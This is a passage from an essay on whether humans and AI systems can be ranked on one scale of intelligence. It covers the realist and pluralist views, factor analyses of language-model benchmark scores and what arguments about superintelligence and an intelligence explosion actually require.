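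Immanuel Kant argued instead that people have dignity because they can act on moral reasons, and that dignity doesn't come in degrees. But some people are better than others at reasoning about morality. John Rawls answered this objection by comparing people to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. In the same way, he argued, everyone whose capacity for a sense of justice reaches a certain minimum is owed equal justice. This answer doesn't clearly protect people whose disabilities leave them below the minimum. Singer's principle does, because it requires only that they have interests.

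By contrast, Shelly Kagan argued in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that beings with more developed mental capacities have a higher moral status, so that a person counts for more than a mouse. Many people share that intuition. But the capacities Kagan has in mind include more than intelligence, and a ranking by test scores would not settle who has them.

The argument that superior intelligence gives someone a right to rule is weaker still. Thomas Jefferson kept slaves and favoured a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent, yet he wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property. David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but has no right to enforce the diet. Authority over others needs some further justification,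 such as their consent or a fair procedure.

Defenders of rule by the able have usually argued that it produces better results, rather than that able people have greater worth. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, and Jason Brennan has argued more recently that incompetent voters put everyone else at risk. Their arguments require rulers who are competent at governing, which is much narrower than general intelligence, and who will use that competence for other people's benefit. A high rank in intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will, because on Legg and Hutter's definition an agent can be extremely intelligent and have terrible goals. Its intelligence would then be a reason to keep it out of power.

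Cave describes a dilemma for people whose position has rested on the idea that superior intelligence confers a right to rule. Once a machine is more intelligent than they are, they must either give up their position to it or abandon the idea.

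## Whether one scale can hold humans and machines, from 2023

Cave's dilemma arises only if a machine can be more intelligent than the people in charge, and that requires a scale with a place for both. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard set out the two main positions on whether such a scale exists. They call them intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism, and each makes three claims:

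| | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal process of computation, found in every intelligent system | Many processes that have no common measure |
| What scientists can learn | They can discover the universal process | They can understand each process only in the surroundings that shaped it |
| Ranking | Researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate the universal process | Ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless |

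Realism is close to the objective view but adds a claim about how intelligence works. Pluralism goes further than the pragmatic view. The pragmatic view lets anyone rank a person and a machine for a stated use, but a strict pluralist thinks the two aren't solving the same problem even then. Oldenburg and colleagues treat realism and pluralism as ends of a spectrum. Someone in between could, for example, believe in a universal process but test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure the whole.

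Even if realism about intelligence is true, there may be no single ranking of all systems. Which system does best may depend on how much time, memory or energy each is allowed, so a single ranking requires fixing those amounts first.

### The desert ant

A desert ant can head straight back to its nest across ground with no landmarks because it keeps track of how far it has walked in each direction. If it has gone 30 metres north and 40 metres east, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. In a forest, where obstacles block the direct route, an animal would do better to steer by landmarks. Pluralists conclude that either there is no best way to navigate or the best way depends on the surroundings, neither of which fits a universal standard.

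Realists answer that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, planning a good route under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that only an outside observer sees a planning problem, and that ants merely follow chemical gradients that happened to work. But this describes the desert ant poorly, since Oldenburg and colleagues themselves say it calculates its way home from distance and direction. Anyone can check whether an ant gets home and how long it takes, and compare this with a person's attempt on the same ground.

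The realists are more convincing on this point, but a shared problem doesn't give them a single scale. Suppose an ant navigates better than a hiker without instruments on a salt flat, but worse in a wood. To say which is the better navigator overall, someone must decide how much salt flats count compared with woods.

### The same results, read two ways

Language models improve along a smooth, predictable curve as developers give them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training text and more computing power. Realists take this as evidence of one underlying process, because the same changes improve a model's translation, mathematics and programming. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence for much the same reason. Pluralists answer that huge amounts of text contain enough patterns for a model to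 do many separate things well. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating each success as a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted an engineer who compared this to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is making progress towards the moon.

Realists and pluralists also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Pluralists suspect that the scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. If a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve 11% of such problems. At 90% it will solve 35%, and at 99% it will solve 90%.

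When a model fails, realists expect engineers to add what is missing, while pluralists see a basic mismatch between human thinking and statistical pattern-matching. This disagreement is partly testable, because a basic mismatch shouldn't disappear with better engineering. The winning score on the second set of ARC puzzles has passed 90%, so anyone who expected a permanent ceiling there was wrong. A pluralist can still say that developers have mastered one more kind of task, but this answer gets weaker each time the same model masters another kind.

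The two sides also worry about different risks. Realists tend to fear a single system that generally surpasses people, and to favour rules based on what a model can do. Pluralists tend to worry most about biased court software, lost jobs and misinformation, and to favour rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, though the Act also has rules for general-purpose models.

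### Whether pluralism empties the word

Pluralists judge each system in its own surroundings, but Oldenburg and colleagues admit that if intelligence is any cognitive strategy that works in its environment, most surviving species have it and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest it may be more useful to ask how dangerous a system is to others, how efficient it is, or how innovative it is compared with other systems.

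That definition causes the trouble, and a pluralist could choose a better one. No single scale fits both weightlifters and marathon runners, but "athletic" still means something, because some people are bad at every sport. Similarly, a pluralist could say that an intelligent system must be able to learn, but that there are many ways to learn. People could then compare systems by how well they learn. If one animal learned faster than another at every task both could attempt, it would be odd to call the comparison meaningless. Pluralists can keep the word "intelligent" useful, but probably only if they accept some comparisons.

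Their argument against all comparisons is also too broad. They claim that a fair comparison must take account of each agent's exact surroundings, which no other agent shares. By that reasoning, nobody could fairly compare two chess players who grew up in different towns.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take a position between realism and pluralism. For them, a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different surroundings. This ability is real and comes in degrees, and a chess program has less of it than a person by almost any plausible measure. But they argue that it doesn't reduce to one number:

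1. There are a great many possible goals and environments.
2. A system can be good at achieving some goals and bad at achieving others.
3. There is no definitive way to sort goals and environments into types, or to decide how much each type counts.
4. Any single score therefore depends on arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible gives it something very different.

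Legg and Hutter started from a similar definition and tried to set the weights by simplicity, but their weights depend on the choice of reference machine. A realist can also reply that arbitrary weights do little harm if abilities rise and fall together. How far they do is an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for this reply, since they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated.

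They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, in either what a system does or how it does it, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest so far. It can combine insights that are beyond people with mistakes that few people would make.

This affects how to interpret isolated failures. Researchers can make an image-labelling program badly mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, though some critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had not really learned what they seem to recognise. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general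 intelligence. If every system had a place on one scale, a mistake that no child would make might put a system below a child. Without such a scale, the mistake shows only that the system has trouble with that kind of case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise caution that a machine's high IQ score doesn't show that it has the other abilities that would go with that score in a person.

This is good advice about overall verdicts, but failures still matter. If a program reads 99.9% of scans correctly, the hospital still needs to know what causes the remaining mistakes, especially if someone could cause them on purpose. A long list of unrelated failures also counts against a system's generality, which depends on the range of things it can do.

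Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two are built differently. Their argument against a single scale doesn't depend on this prediction, because even if machines became better than people at everything, there might be no single number for how much better.

### Comparing without a common scale

The philosopher Paul Dumouchel rejected a universal scale before ChatGPT existed. In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2019), he holds that comparisons of human and artificial intelligence are "always local and partial" and concern specific abilities, such as detecting cancer. On this view, it is misleading to ask whether AI can surpass us, because people build such systems precisely to do what people can't do, or can't do as well.

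Even without a common scale, people can ask how humans and machines differ. A person has one body, which can be in only one place at a time, and this ties knowledge to action. Someone who looks up the next bus usually wants to catch it, whereas a program that finds the same answer has nothing at stake. A ranking by accuracy would miss this difference. Dumouchel argues that it matters for responsibility, since people can blame or punish only an agent with interests of its own.

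However, Dumouchel also dismisses worries about a superintelligent takeover as "opium for the people", partly because there is no common scale of intelligence. This doesn't follow. Deep Blue didn't need to be more intelligent than Kasparov overall to beat him at chess, and a machine wouldn't need to be more intelligent overall to beat people at strategy or persuasion.

### Intelligence in the eye of the beholder

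In the Aeon essay *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam try to explain why people believe in a single scale. They argue that intelligence is a human shortcut for noticing valued traits in other people. Our ancestors' survival depended on knowing whom to copy, befriend or avoid. Planning, using tools and communicating well tended to occur together in people, so people came to see them as one quality. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real for someone standing in the right place, although its separate bands depend on human eyes and culture.

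Inferring one ability from another works less well for other species than for humans. Someone who speaks in complex sentences can probably also plan dinner, because language is a sign of being human and humans are good at planning. A sea otter that uses tools may have none of the other abilities that go with tool use in people.

Desmond and Haslam also think that people credit something with intelligence when its success surprises them. Some jumping spiders can plan a roundabout route to their prey and keep to that route after losing sight of the prey. This impresses people who didn't expect it of a spider, but the spiders had been doing it all along. When people get used to such a performance, they withdraw the credit, which would explain the AI effect.

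This account of how people's judgements change is plausible, but surprise can't fully explain them. A grandmaster still seems intelligent after winning a hundredth game that everyone expected her to win. Even if judging something intelligent is an evolved shortcut, intelligence could still be real, just as the leopards people evolved to notice are real. Desmond and Haslam accept that the separate traits are real and deny only that they form a single trait. In people the traits do go together to some extent, as the evidence for g shows. The essay is most convincing in arguing against expecting the same combination of traits in animals and machines.

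If intelligence depends partly on who is judging, different people should reach different verdicts on the same machines. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. They largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence, with 86% choosing generalisation, 83% choosing adaptability and the same share choosing reasoning. These choices hardly varied with field or career stage. But only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and this did vary with career stage. About 56% of students agreed, compared with 48% of postdoctoral researchers and 23% of senior researchers. The 16% who wanted to create intelligent technology were also more likely to agree.

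About 40% of respondents expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. When respondents judged a list of living things and machines, more of them said ants were intelligent than said language models were. Language models came just above amoebas.

The survey doesn't show that the disagreement is only a matter of perspective. People who share criteria can still disagree about whether a system meets them, and 62% of respondents thought no existing test measures intelligence adequately. The survey is also a poor guide to current opinion, because most respondents were academics, mainly in Europe and North America, and they answered before the models of 2026 existed.

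### A general factor among AI models

The best evidence for realism comes from the models' test scores. As with Spearman's schoolboys, language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The scores on 12 tests pointed to a strong general factor.

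Later work found similar patterns in other samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used standard benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) used creative tasks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looked at how the pattern changed over time. The newest of these studies, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used a July 2026 leaderboard that included tests of paid work. Zhu counted the same model at different levels of reasoning effort as separate entries.

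| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These shares are higher than the 40–60% typical of people. The same pattern appears in tests of whether models understand the physical world. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), one component explained 55% of the variance in 12 such tests, and models' scores on that component correlated at 0.95 with their scores on general tests.

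In Zhu's data, the average correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79, which is high enough to make the choice of weights much less important. Suppose every pair correlated at 0.79, and two people divided the 12 benchmarks between them, each scoring the models on the average of six. Their results would correlate at about 0.96, and they would disagree mainly about models that were close together. For ranking today's language models against one another, a single score works nearly as well as a realist could want.

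This doesn't show that a single ability explains the scores. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow. Likewise, large new models might beat small old ones at everything for many separate reasons. Researchers can check this by predicting each model's score on each test from its size or release date, then correlating the differences between the actual and predicted scores.

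When Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size on 19 tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer adjusted for release date, and the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, the same adjustment reduced the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. That estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 points.

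Size and date therefore seem to explain only part of the pattern. Even the part that size explains may not count against realism. If larger networks are better at everything because they have more general ability, adjusting for size removes some of what researchers want to measure.

Shared training is harder to rule out. Most developers train the same basic type of network on overlapping internet text and aim at the same benchmarks, which alone might make their models' abilities rise together. Settling the matter would require testing many capable models with different designs and training material. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

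There are some signs of more than one factor. Zhu removed each work benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the others. A single average explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores and three factors explained 81%, but the advantage disappeared with a different kind of prediction method. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to the answers of 5,055 models, and one of the factors mainly reflected resistance to common misconceptions. But the number of factors was chosen beforehand, partly because three gave stable and interpretable results, so the result doesn't show that one factor would have been too few.

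Krakauer argues that specialised abilities are emerging beneath the general factor. In the most recent period of that study, the largest component explained only 64% of the variance, but the sample contained just four models. Krakauer also removed the general component from the scores and found mostly negative correlations among the remainders, with an average of −0.24. But subtracting a nearly equally weighted average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so their correlations have to average about −0.25 whatever the tests measure.

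The larger problem for realism is that this factor, like g, describes only differences within one group. Researchers have now found a general factor in people, dogs, orangutans and language models, which a realist can cite as support, but it may not be the same factor each time. The language models also aren't an independent case, because they learned from text that people wrote. The weights matter again when the comparison includes a person. GPT-5 and the invented adult, for example, changed places when the weights changed. So we can have a fairly stable ranking of language models without having one that includes people.

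### What needs a single scale

Many claims about powerful AI sound as if they require a single scale of intelligence, but most need less than that:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI's intelligence is growing exponentially | A single scale with meaningful ratios |
| AI is as intelligent as a person overall | A single scale, or an agreed way to weigh strengths against weaknesses |
| AI is better than people at everything on a list | A test of each ability, but no weights |
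| AI has proved more famous theorems than any person | A list of theorems and a rule for counting |
| This system can break into a hospital's computers | A test of that task |

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it has a linear order. An order alone isn't enough, because if four successive models score 1, 2, 4 and 8, someone could relabel the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 without changing the order, and the exponential growth would disappear. By contrast, computing power can grow exponentially, and so can the length of the tasks a model can complete, because hours have meaningful ratios.

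A single threshold for AGI has a similar problem. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how a panel of experts would decide that a machine had reached human-level intelligence. If there were one scale, a machine that went from below human level to above it would have to pass through human level. Without one, machines overtake people at different things at different times, as they did at arithmetic decades ago and at chess in 1997. The panel could still use a list of abilities with a pass mark for each, but someone would have to choose the abilities and the marks.

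The concept of superintelligence requires fewer assumptions than many of its critics suppose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. This is close to dominance, but allows a few exceptions. Applying the definition requires choosing which domains are of interest, but not weighing them against one another.

Mathematics offers a clear example of how humans and machines can be compared without a common scale. Suppose mathematicians agreed on a list of 100 famous open problems, and AI systems then solved 16 of them in six months, when people had never solved more than four in a year. The result would depend on the list, and easier problems would count the same as harder ones. But someone who rejects every scale of intelligence could still accept that AI had solved four times as many of these problems in six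 months as people had in their best year.

The best-known argument that AI could soon leave people far behind doesn't need a single scale either. In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument relies only on the machine's skill at design, so a machine that was much better than people at designing AI but no better at poetry could start the same process.

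In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines could improve greatly, and his argument does not require their capacities to add up to one thing called intelligence. Suppose that any increase in some capacity brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. If people can build a system with more of this capacity than they have, that system can build a better one, and so on. If some other capacity that people care about rises with the first, it will increase greatly too.

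Whether the process would take off depends on how large the improvements are. If each generation is 10% better at design than the last, the twenty-fifth successor will be almost eleven times as good as the original. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no successor will be more than about 21% better than the original. Which case is closer to the truth is a factual question about AI research that a definition of intelligence won't answer.

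Pluralism matters more for Chalmers's other condition, that the capacities people care about rise together. If abilities were entirely separate, a system brilliant at designing AI might remain harmless in every other way. The general factor among language models is some evidence against relying on such separation, because their abilities have mostly improved together so far, whatever the cause.

People guarding against a particular danger don't need to settle any of this. A hospital worried about hacking needs to know whether a system can find and exploit a flaw in its software, how often it succeeds and what each attempt costs. The hospital wouldn't be safe just because the system had a middling score on an overall index or sometimes failed at things a child can do.
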